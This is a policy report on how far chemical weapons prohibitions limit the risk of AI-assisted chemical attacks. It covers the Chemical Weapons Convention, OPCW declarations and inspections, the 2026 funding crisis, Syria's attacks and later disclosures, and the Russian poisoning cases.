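# How much existing chemical weapons prohibitions constrain the risk of AI-assisted chemical attack

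## What do the chemical weapons prohibitions forbid, and how are they meant to prevent an attack?

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals made, kept or released to kill or injure, and the munitions and equipment built to deliver them. Armies used them on a large scale in the First World War, and several states and a few terrorist groups have used them since. International law now forbids them almost completely, mainly through the Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), a 1993 treaty that has been in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Convention. These rules were written long before software could answer anyone's questions about chemistry.

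### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war, but it did not stop governments from researching, manufacturing or stockpiling them. Many governments joined with reservations that bound them only towards other parties, and only until an enemy broke the Protocol. In practice, they were promising not to use these weapons first, and the large powers kept arsenals for retaliation through the Second World War and most of the Cold War. The Protocol had no inspectors and no provisions against attacks by private groups.

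The Convention goes much further. Under Article I, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Obligations*, each state party (a country bound by the treaty) undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations for using them. This wording rules out the old exception for retaliation. Parties must also destroy any chemical weapons they own. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023.

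Article I also forbids a state party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. "Anyone" includes terrorists and private individuals as well as other governments. It is less clear whether the clause constrains a company whose AI system gives the assistance, because the parties to the treaty are states.

According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, the Convention has 193 parties. These include four that are not members of the United Nations, such as the Holy See. Only four UN members remain outside the Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Few arms control treaties have nearly as many parties, but the number of parties is a poor guide to what each one does at home.

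### The general purpose criterion

A ban on chemical weapons has to define them, and a list of forbidden poisons would not work as the definition. Many poisonous chemicals are widely used for harmless purposes, so a list that included them would shut down ordinary industry. A list would also miss any chemical its drafters did not know about.

Article II avoids both problems by defining the weapon through its purpose. All toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that go into making them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", in the wording that the OPCW publishes, and then only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes fall under four heads:

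- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Chlorine is the standard example of a chemical whose legal status depends on its purpose. Waterworks lawfully use it to disinfect drinking water, and factories lawfully consume it in enormous volumes. If someone releases it to hurt people, it is a chemical weapon, and it legally became one when that person acquired it for that purpose. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the disarmament blog The Trench, explains that the treaty prohibits toxic chemicals by default and allows people to hold them only for permitted purposes.

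A holder's purpose is hard to inspect, so the requirement on types and quantities matters. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency, under which the type and quantity of chemicals a party holds must suit its stated peaceful use. A waterworks, for example, can justify its chlorine by the water it treats. A holder who has no such justification is open to challenge, even if nobody can prove what he intended.

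The definition also covers all toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", including those that nobody has made yet and those that a computer program suggested. AI therefore creates no legal gap in the definition, but detecting violations and enforcing the prohibition are difficult.

### What the Schedules add

The Convention has three lists, called the Schedules. They identify the chemicals that states must report to the OPCW, open to its inspectors and restrict in trade. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

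The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Chemicals* gives roughly these criteria. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons, or a high potential to become weapons, and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have served as weapons, could do so, or are important in making weapons, but that industry may produce in large quantities. Controls loosen from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3 because strict rules would disrupt more ordinary commerce for the later schedules.

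Chlorine is on none of the three Schedules. According to The Trench, this is because the negotiators did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again, and because the world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for any system of reporting and inspection to follow. The OPCW does not routinely track chemicals that are not on the Schedules, but using them as weapons is still just as illegal.

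According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the treaty's Schedules over its general purpose criterion, and this has influenced its positions on chlorine and on the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018. The dispute is more political than legal, because the annex is clear. It still shows why the criterion, though it is the part of the treaty best suited to new chemicals, is easier to contest than the Schedules, since governments can argue about a chemical's purpose but anyone can check whether it is listed.

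### How a treaty between states reaches a person

The Convention binds governments and does not itself create crimes with which individuals can be charged. According to OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), the treaty "is not self-executing", and each party has to give it force in domestic law. Article VII therefore requires every party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. These penalties must also apply to the party's nationals abroad.

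Such a law must cover at least seven things, which OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) calls the "initial measures": the treaty's definitions, controls on scheduled and other toxic chemicals, the prohibitions, the penalties, their application to nationals abroad, a legal basis for detailed regulations, and a national office to deal with the OPCW. Countries with chemical plants that they must declare to the OPCW need further rules.

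Many countries' laws do not cover all seven measures. In a March 2026 note, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 parties whose laws cover all of them, 36 whose laws cover some, and 26 that either had no such law or had not told the organisation of one. The number with laws covering all seven has risen slowly, from 107 in 2013. These totals rely on governments' own reports, and the 2025 overview found that some governments were unsure what their own laws contained.

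The general purpose criterion applies to a private person only if national law includes it. The OPCW found that by July 2025, 148 parties had fully written the definition of a chemical weapon into their law, but only 139 had fully included the permitted purposes that the definition depends on. National law also lags behind changes to the treaty's lists of chemicals. Parties added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had the change in force in national law, and 99 either had not adopted it or had not reported on it.

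A good law implementing the prohibitions makes it an offence to develop or acquire a chemical weapon, so the police can arrest someone who has not yet hurt anyone. Without one, they may have to wait or look for a lesser charge. The lack of such a law perhaps matters less once an attack has happened, since murder and poisoning are crimes everywhere.

A very broad law can cause problems of its own, as in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Federal prosecutors had used the American implementing statute against a woman who smeared irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended a law against chemical warfare to cover a local assault. The prosecutors still had a reasonable argument that the statute's definition, read literally, covered her conduct, which shows how broad the definition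 is.

### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, the UN Security Council tried to fill two gaps in the Convention with Resolution 1540. A handful of countries never joined the treaty, and its declarations and inspections mainly cover states and their industries, not people acting without a state behind them. The Council had become worried about such people after the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of a private network selling nuclear technology.

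The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every UN member, so the resolution also applies to Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. All states must refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid these actors to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons, and they must control related materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export controls.

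Much of this is familiar to a country already in the Convention. The OPCW describes the two instruments as "mutually reinforcing" in national legislation, chemical security, and customs and border control, and its staff teach them together at workshops for governments. The resolution's weakness is enforcement. A committee and a small group of experts collect national reports and arrange help, but there is no inspectorate, and the resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them.

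### Four ways a ban can lower the risk

These prohibitions do not physically prevent anyone from carrying out a chemical attack. In 2001, the OPCW's governing council took the view that fully implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention itself helps counter terrorism. That is plausible, but it requires some mechanism by which implementation prevents attacks, and there are four possible ones.

First, a ban can reduce intent by making people less willing to try an attack, even people who could get away with it. The OPCW argues that universal membership "consolidates the international norm" against these weapons. The norm has practical effects on a government, whose army does not train with such weapons, whose officers do not expect to use them, and whose allies would object. The effect on a terrorist group could go either way, because the taboo may put off supporters the group needs, or the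 horror may be the weapons' appeal.

The prohibitions are also meant to limit access to materials. Once a stockpile has been destroyed, nobody can steal from it, and almost nobody can lawfully sell a Schedule 1 chemical. For other chemicals, the treaty relies on governments, which must take "necessary measures" to ensure that toxic chemicals, listed or not, are used only for permitted purposes. The OPCW suggests reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls. It has also been drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines for smaller firms that sell chemicals. How well such measures work will depend heavily on how common the chemical is.

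The third way the prohibitions are meant to prevent an attack is through detection. A secret military programme has to stay hidden from OPCW inspectors and foreign intelligence services. A lone plotter will never meet an inspector, but he may be caught if a supplier reports a suspicious order or if police already have a law against what he is preparing.

Punishment comes last, and it requires a law that makes the act a crime, a court with jurisdiction and an official finding of who did it, known as attribution. The OPCW now has investigators for attribution. Punishment works partly by deterring others, so it also affects intent, though it does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

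AI affects these four unevenly, and three terms help explain how. *Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over what they could do without it, for instance with a search engine and a library. A *bottleneck* is a stage at which most attempted attacks fail. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and that written instructions do not fully convey.

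How much AI advice raises the risk of an attack depends on how often attempts would otherwise fail for lack of knowledge, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an attempt requires working out what to do, obtaining the materials unnoticed, and doing the practical work, and the chances of success at these stages are one in five, one in five and one in ten. Multiplying them gives an overall success rate of one in 250. If AI advice raises the first chance to four in five, the overall rate rises fourfold, to about one in 63. If nine in ten people could already pass the first stage unaided, even perfect advice would raise the overall rate by only about a ninth. Controls that halve the chance of obtaining materials would halve the overall rate however much the advice helps.

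The Convention does not forbid knowledge of chemistry, so it does little directly to constrain the first stage. If it protects against AI-assisted attackers at all, it must do so by restricting materials, raising the risk of discovery, and reducing the number of people who try. Multiplying the stages together slightly overstates the effect of the controls, because it treats the stages as independent when a better-informed attacker may do better at all of them.

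## What does the OPCW check, and what lies outside its view?

The OPCW's inspectors are supposed to catch governments that make chemical weapons in secret. They start from what each government reports about its own chemical industry, visit a sample of the reported sites, and go anywhere else only when a state party asks them to.

### What governments declare

Article VI of the Convention obliges every party to "make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities", as quoted in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). A declaration covers the production, processing, consumption, import and export of chemicals on the three Schedules. It also covers a much larger group of factories that make other organic chemicals. The OPCW calls these factories "other chemical production facilities", and the negotiators included them because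 some have equipment that could be used to make weapons.

Governments have to get this information from companies. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). British law requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to answer the authority's questions and let OPCW inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make, hold or use the most toxic ones needs a licence. The OPCW therefore knows no more about British industry than British officials do, and the same is true for every other member.

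In its annual report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 102 parties that had declared their activities for the previous year. Only 76 of them met the deadline.

The OPCW can check one government's trade declarations against another's, since the sender and the receiver should both report the same shipment. This works well for Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals. Governments declared 29 transfers of these chemicals in 2023, and both sides reported 28 of them. It works much less well for Schedules 2 and 3, where 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to require a declaration (70%) showed a discrepancy, and 89 countries were involved. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical, since two governments may classify a shipment differently or count it in different years, and the OPCW follows them up. But because mismatches are so common, each one is weak evidence of a real problem,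 and sorting the real problems from the errors takes a lot of staff time. Some experts have proposed AI tools for this work.

### How often inspectors visit a factory

At the end of 2024, 80 parties had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to routine inspection. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The average time between visits to a site is the number of sites in its category divided by the number of inspections in a year.

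| Category | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Sites ÷ inspections | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | about 2½ years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 | just under 5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37.4 | about 37 years |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 130 | 34.2 | about 34 years |
| All sites | 5,072 | 200 | 25.4 | about 25 years |

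The 2024 inspections give much the same result, with a somewhat longer gap for Schedule 2 and a slightly shorter one for the largest group.

These are averages. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites and the unscheduled plants partly at random, so it may inspect one factory twice in a decade and another not at all. If the choice were purely random, a plant in the largest category would have a 2.9% chance of a visit in any year and about a one in four chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.9707¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). The real odds vary. For example, some sites belong to more than one category, and a visit under one category also counts under the other, which makes another early visit less likely.

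The OPCW also spends more time on inspections where the chemicals are more dangerous. In 2024 an average Schedule 1 inspection took about 21 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), and a Schedule 2 inspection took 18. An inspection of a plant making unscheduled chemicals took about eight, or two days for a team of four.

Inspectors mostly find problems with paperwork. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for a compliance question that an inspection leaves open. Eleven of the 200 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three visits were to plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. Inspectors took and analysed samples on six visits.

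A clean record like this is about as likely if a government is breaking the rules at an undeclared site as it is if all governments are complying, so it is weak evidence about secret programmes. The inspections do make it risky for a government to misuse its declared industry, which matters because a large programme is easier to run with the help of existing plants and suppliers.

The OPCW also carries out fewer inspections than it used to. It conducted 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. The number had recovered to only 200 by 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Member states approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In its statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation pressed for the higher figure and insisted that it was a restoration, not an increase. Even at 241 inspections a year, the average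 gap between inspections across all sites would be 21 years. By March 2026 the Director-General had warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's 210.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The OPCW has verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that governments declared. Eight parties declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one country that has asked the OPCW not to name it. Of this, 70,494 tonnes were in Category 1, which covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals. The eight also declared nearly 418,000 unfilled munitions and other items. OPCW staff monitored the destruction continuously, according to an OPCW background paper published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. By July 2023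 they had verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile, in the United States. They had also certified that all 97 declared production facilities, in 14 countries, were either destroyed or converted to peaceful use.

Destroying chemical weapons and the plants that made them leaves nothing to steal. It also sets back any government that might want an arsenal again, since that government would have to rebuild both. An AI system cannot shorten that work by much if the slow part is construction.

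However, the total covers only declared weapons. A government may have declared only part of what it had, as Syria did, and the four UN members outside the Convention have no duty to declare anything. The total also excludes weapons left over from earlier wars, which the OPCW handles separately. Nineteen parties have declared some 157,000 old munitions made before 1946, and they had reported destroying about 78% of them by the end of 2024. Japan abandoned many more in China during its occupation. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, leaving about 25,000, and crews are still digging them up. The Director-General told the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, that nobody should describe the period of destruction as over until that work is finished.

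*Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how the OPCW has turned to preventing new arsenals now that the large ones are gone. Prevention is harder to verify than destruction, because inspectors can watch a known weapon being destroyed but cannot show that a country has no secret workshop.

### The inspection nobody has requested

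Under the Convention, any party may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at sites left out of its declaration, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or beyond the treaty's scope. Few arms control treaties contain a power this strong, even though the host may negotiate over what the inspectors see inside and may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

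No state party has ever requested a challenge inspection, but inspectors still train for them. In 2024 they practised reconnaissance, negotiation and handling evidence.

Governments rarely explain why they did not make a request, so their reasons must partly be inferred. The most important is probably the fear of finding nothing. The accuser has to name a place, and if its information is wrong or out of date, the accused government gets a clean report from a respected international body. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and can lose an intelligence source as a result. It has to expect a request in return, aimed at its own defence laboratories or chemical firms. If the Council later decides that the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. After almost thirty years without a request, the first one would look like a very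 serious escalation, so each government has a reason to let another go first.

A state that suspects a violation can also take easier steps than requesting an inspection, as American policy towards Iran shows. In July 2025, US Ambassador Nicole Shampaine told the Executive Council that Iran was pursuing drug-based agents for offensive purposes, a concern Washington had been raising since 2018 (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*). The US had imposed sanctions on an Iranian research group and its director, and Shampaine called on Iran to destroy its programme verifiably, but she did not request an inspection. By November 2026 the accusations had become more urgent. In a Jerusalem Post opinion piece, *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz cited reports that Israel had warned Washington that Iran was considering using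 chemical weapons. They also noted an American assessment that China was conducting research possibly connected to such weapons.

The absence of challenge inspections is not evidence that there are no secret programmes, nor does it show that the accusers are bluffing. Such suspicions stay unresolved. A government considering a secret programme today probably worries more about foreign intelligence services and sanctions than about a challenge inspection. The possibility of one may have deterred some governments, but there is no good way to measure that.

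### Investigating a reported attack

After a reported chemical attack, a member state can ask the OPCW for an investigation of alleged use. None did in 2024. The OPCW has mostly investigated through other arrangements that members set up as cases arose. In Syria, one team works out whether an attacker used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and another, which members voted to create in 2018, identifies the attacker. In Ukraine, the OPCW has made three "technical assistance visits" at the government's request.

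One of those visits, for example, followed an incident that Ukraine reported near the front line on 20 September 2024. The OPCW team interviewed witnesses, collected documents and digital files, and received three samples that Ukrainians had gathered: a grenade shell and two lots of soil. The team examined the files' metadata and confirmed that the record of who had handled the evidence was unbroken. Two laboratories then independently analysed the samples, and both found CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW published the results on 18 November.

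The scientific side of this system is strong. At the end of 2024, the OPCW had 30 approved laboratories for environmental samples and 18 for biomedical samples, all of which must keep passing its proficiency tests. Missions outside the routine programme, such as those in Syria and Ukraine, used 820 inspector-days that year, compared with 2,223 for all industry inspections.

The weakness is that the OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). For example, the United States had concluded that Sudan used chemical weapons in its civil war, and the Director-General called the allegations a serious concern. But in March 2026 the OPCW had still not received what he considered a "sufficiently substantiated request", so the matter stayed with the governments. Identifying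 who carried out an attack is harder still, because the OPCW's standing mandate to do so covers only Syria. For any other country, the members would have to decide case by case.

### Why small groups are a matter for the police

This verification system works at the scale of a state or an industry. Governments file the declarations, inspectors visit commercial plants and official facilities, and only a government can request anything beyond routine checks. That scale reflects the threat the negotiators faced. The 70,494 tonnes of Category 1 weapons average more than 700 tonnes for each of the 97 declared production facilities. This ratio is crude because the facilities did different jobs, but it gives a sense of the size of the programmes the Convention was meant to end.

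The OPCW's inspection system was not designed to find a small group working in a private space. Inspectors cannot arrest anyone, and they cannot search a private home on their own initiative. The Convention leaves such people to national police, customs officers and security services, who act under the criminal laws that Article VII requires. This division of labour is deliberate, because no international body could do ordinary police work in 193 countries. The Director-General said in March 2026 that national implementation, together with the capacity to protect citizens from chemical incidents, was still "the most effective preventive measure" available to members.

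If AI systems mainly help people who lack training, countries will have to contain most of the added danger through policing and national laws, many of which are still incomplete. A government that used AI to speed up its research, however, would still need somewhere to produce and store the weapons, and the chance of discovery there would depend on the same declarations, inspections and foreign intelligence as before.

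The OPCW does help member states with their domestic work, mainly through training. In 2024 it ran 97 courses and other activities for 2,765 experts from these states, on subjects including drafting laws and responding to chemical incidents.

### The funding crisis of 2026

The OPCW is a small organisation. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). Nearly all of the money comes from annual dues, and late payment is an old problem. When members adopted the budget in November 2025, 32 parties were in arrears, and the OPCW had to draw €3 million from its reserve that year to cover the gap.

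The United States, the OPCW's largest contributor, had paid roughly 20% of its $17 million dues for 2026 by mid-November, according to Stricker and Koblentz. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, describes this as a halt in funding, although some money did arrive. American dues have run late before, partly because the American and OPCW financial years start in different months, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* explains. This time the consequences are much worse. In July the OPCW's financial advisers warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections around the world, which they called unprecedented, and by October the reserve was empty.

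On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the annual budget was missing, as Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The Russian state agency Sputnik, reporting the same speech in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), put the shortfall at about €20 million. The unpaid American share is about $13.6 million, or a little over €12 million at the exchange rate Deutsch used. That is about three-fifths of the shortfall, so other members must owe a substantial amount too.

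Dallafior ordered all OPCW staff to pause operational activities from 1 December to take stock and rethink the plans for 2027. Operations were also at risk of stopping from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

The most immediate loss may be in Syria, where the destruction of banned munitions might have to pause. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had confirmed destroyed since 2014. Weapons that have not yet been found or destroyed are a risk because anyone who obtained them would not need to make their own, with or without AI.

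A short pause would do less harm to industry inspections. Inspectors completed 46 in a little under three months at the end of 2025, so a month without any would mean perhaps 15 to 20 fewer. If a long pause cut the number to about 80 a year, as in the pandemic, the average gap between visits to the same site would grow from 25 years to 63.

Stricker and Koblentz also list training, technical assistance, hiring and possibly existing jobs as at risk. Cuts to training would affect more than the inspection of states, because training is the main help the OPCW gives to officials who deal with small groups and individuals.

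## What do violations by states show about the strength of the ban?

Most of the evidence that members of the Convention have broken it concerns Syria and Russia. OPCW investigators have concluded that Syria's former government carried out chemical attacks, and many governments hold Russia responsible for several poisonings and for using tear gas in Ukraine. SIPRI also names these two countries as the main compliance concerns. Both had chemists and factories, so their conduct is a fair test of whether the ban restrains a government that is already able to make chemical weapons.

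### Syria joins, and the attacks continue

Syria joined the Convention to avert air strikes. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened to bomb President Bashar al-Assad's government. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) recounts that Assad agreed, under American and Russian pressure, to join the OPCW and hand over his stockpile. Syria acceded on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and in 2014 foreign ships carried the chemicals away for destruction. The OPCW later verified that all the removed chemicals and all 27 facilities had been destroyed.

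This was an achievement in the middle of a civil war, because Assad could no longer use those 1,300 tonnes. But his forces kept using chemical weapons, often chlorine, which any country can hold for ordinary purposes.

The fullest list of the attacks comes from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. By May 2020 its researchers had confirmed 349 of 519 reported attacks, meaning that they rated each one at least "credibly substantiated", the lowest of three levels of confidence (Lütkefend and Schneider 2020, *Methodology*). They generally count munitions that land within 1,000 metres and two hours of one another as a single attack. If the details are too poor to apply that rule, they merge possible attacks into one, which keeps the total down.

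GPPi worked remotely, without physical samples, and relied on doctors, rescue workers, local councils and other partners, as well as media and some armed opposition sources. Its researchers graded these sources and checked them against each other, though they concede that the grading is sometimes subjective. The OPCW has stricter standards and has looked at far fewer cases. By June 2021 it had investigated 77 allegations and found that chemical weapons were definitely or probably involved in 17, according to Rudaw's *Scale of Syrian chemical weapons campaign tracked*. The true number of attacks is therefore uncertain, but even the OPCW's count is too high for them to have been a few isolated lapses.

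An earlier edition of the count, in GPPi's *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), listed 336 attacks. GPPi attributed about 98% of them to the Assad government and the rest to the Islamic State group. It dated roughly 90% of them, or about 300, to after Ghouta. Syria joined the Convention within weeks of Ghouta, so nearly all of these happened while the treaty bound it.

### Naming the attacker

A UN team confirmed in 2013 that the rockets at Ghouta had carried sarin, but it had no mandate to say who fired them. In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including one with sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate.

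In 2018, OPCW members voted to create a team to attribute chemical attacks, which Russia could not block because no member has a veto there. In April 2020 the team attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. A year later it added a fourth, on the town of Saraqib in February 2018, and in 2023 it added the April 2018 chlorine attack on Douma. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

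International bodies have blamed Assad's government for at least nine attacks, or about 3% of those that GPPi attributes to it. A commander ordering one more attack could reasonably have expected that nobody would formally blame him for it. The government as a whole was more likely to be penalized, because a single finding against it was enough.

### What Syria paid

The penalties were not severe enough to stop the attacks. The United States launched air strikes after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*), but the attacks on Saraqib and Douma came after the first of these strikes. Western governments also imposed sanctions on Syrian officials and scientists. Syria's new authorities have detained suspects over the programme, and at least four of them were already on European, British or American sanctions lists, an official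 said in Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*.

The OPCW did not impose its own penalty on Syria until four years after the March 2017 attacks. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare every chemical weapon it still had, and settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. This was a heavy penalty by the OPCW's standards, but losing a vote there mattered little to a government fighting a civil war with Russian and Iranian help.

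Koblentz describes Assad's chemical attacks as part of a desperate bid to stay in power. That probably explains why he continued them, since a ruler who expects to lose his country, and perhaps his life, will put up with a good deal of condemnation.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government, under President Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to cooperate with the OPCW. The OPCW had never accepted Syria's declaration as complete, and 19 of the 26 questions its staff had raised since 2014 were still open. Assad's government had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

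Inspectors began visiting these sites in March 2025. They interviewed former weapons experts and collected boxes of documents. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In March 2026 the regional war forced the team to leave the country for some weeks. When inspectors returned, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites on the northern coast and in the centre of the country. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type that had hit Ghouta (United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the old regime had withheld information and tried to mislead his staff (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means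 for Syria*).

Russia's delegate told the Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and was assigning blame without an adequate investigation. But the new Syrian authorities had helped make the find, and they later declared it. Nakamitsu reported in September that they had amended the original declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Destruction began in August.

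In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with neither Russia nor the United States objecting. As of May, Syria had not completed any of the three measures required to lift the suspension. In November 2025, members had allowed the Council to take progress into account, so that it could restore the rights before Syria completed them, but said the decision set no precedent. That seems sensible, since the penalty had not changed Assad's conduct and keeping it on the government that replaced him would have achieved little.

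*Assad loyalists are regrouping* (Koblentz, 2026) lists Syrian chemical weapons material that nobody has yet properly accounted for: 300 tonnes of mustard agent, tens of tonnes of ingredients for nerve agents, and hundreds to thousands of munitions. The mustard agent alone would equal nearly a quarter of everything Syria declared. Some of this material may have decayed or may no longer exist. In a more worrying case, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

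For more than a decade, the OPCW correctly reported every month that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was inconsistent. But it could not find the hidden weapons until a war, rather than anything in the treaty, brought to power a government that wanted them found.

Syria's courts may now punish those responsible for the country's chemical weapons violations, which the treaty could not do. The authorities are holding 18 suspects, including senior military, political and technical officials, and are preparing a first hearing, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

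### Russia and the poisonings

The accusations against Russia mostly concern attacks on individuals. In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet laboratories developed. Prosecutors charged three men whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

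Britain asked the OPCW to check the chemistry. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British identification of the substance and found it to be very pure, but the OPCW did not say who had made or used it. The case led members to add new nerve agents to the Schedules.

Alexei Navalny, the best-known opponent of Putin's government, collapsed on a flight over Siberia in August 2020 and later recovered in a Berlin hospital. A German military laboratory found a Novichok nerve agent in his samples, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding. Germany then asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's designated laboratories also found a nerve agent from the Novichok family, but the organisation again named no culprit. Russia denied involvement and said it had no evidence of a crime. The following year, 55 states issued a joint statement on the poisoning at the annual meeting of the Convention's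 members, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of that meeting.

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that his samples contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) calls the presence of the toxin conclusive and says that poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death. The five governments infer that Russia was responsible from its custody of him, which they say gave it "means, motive and opportunity". Russia had said that he died of natural causes, and it dismissed the new finding as "a Western propaganda hoax", according to Reuters' *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026).

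National laboratories made this finding, according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026). The five governments reported Russia to the OPCW, but the conclusion is theirs, not the organisation's. Still, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the presence of a South American frog toxin in a prisoner held in the Arctic.

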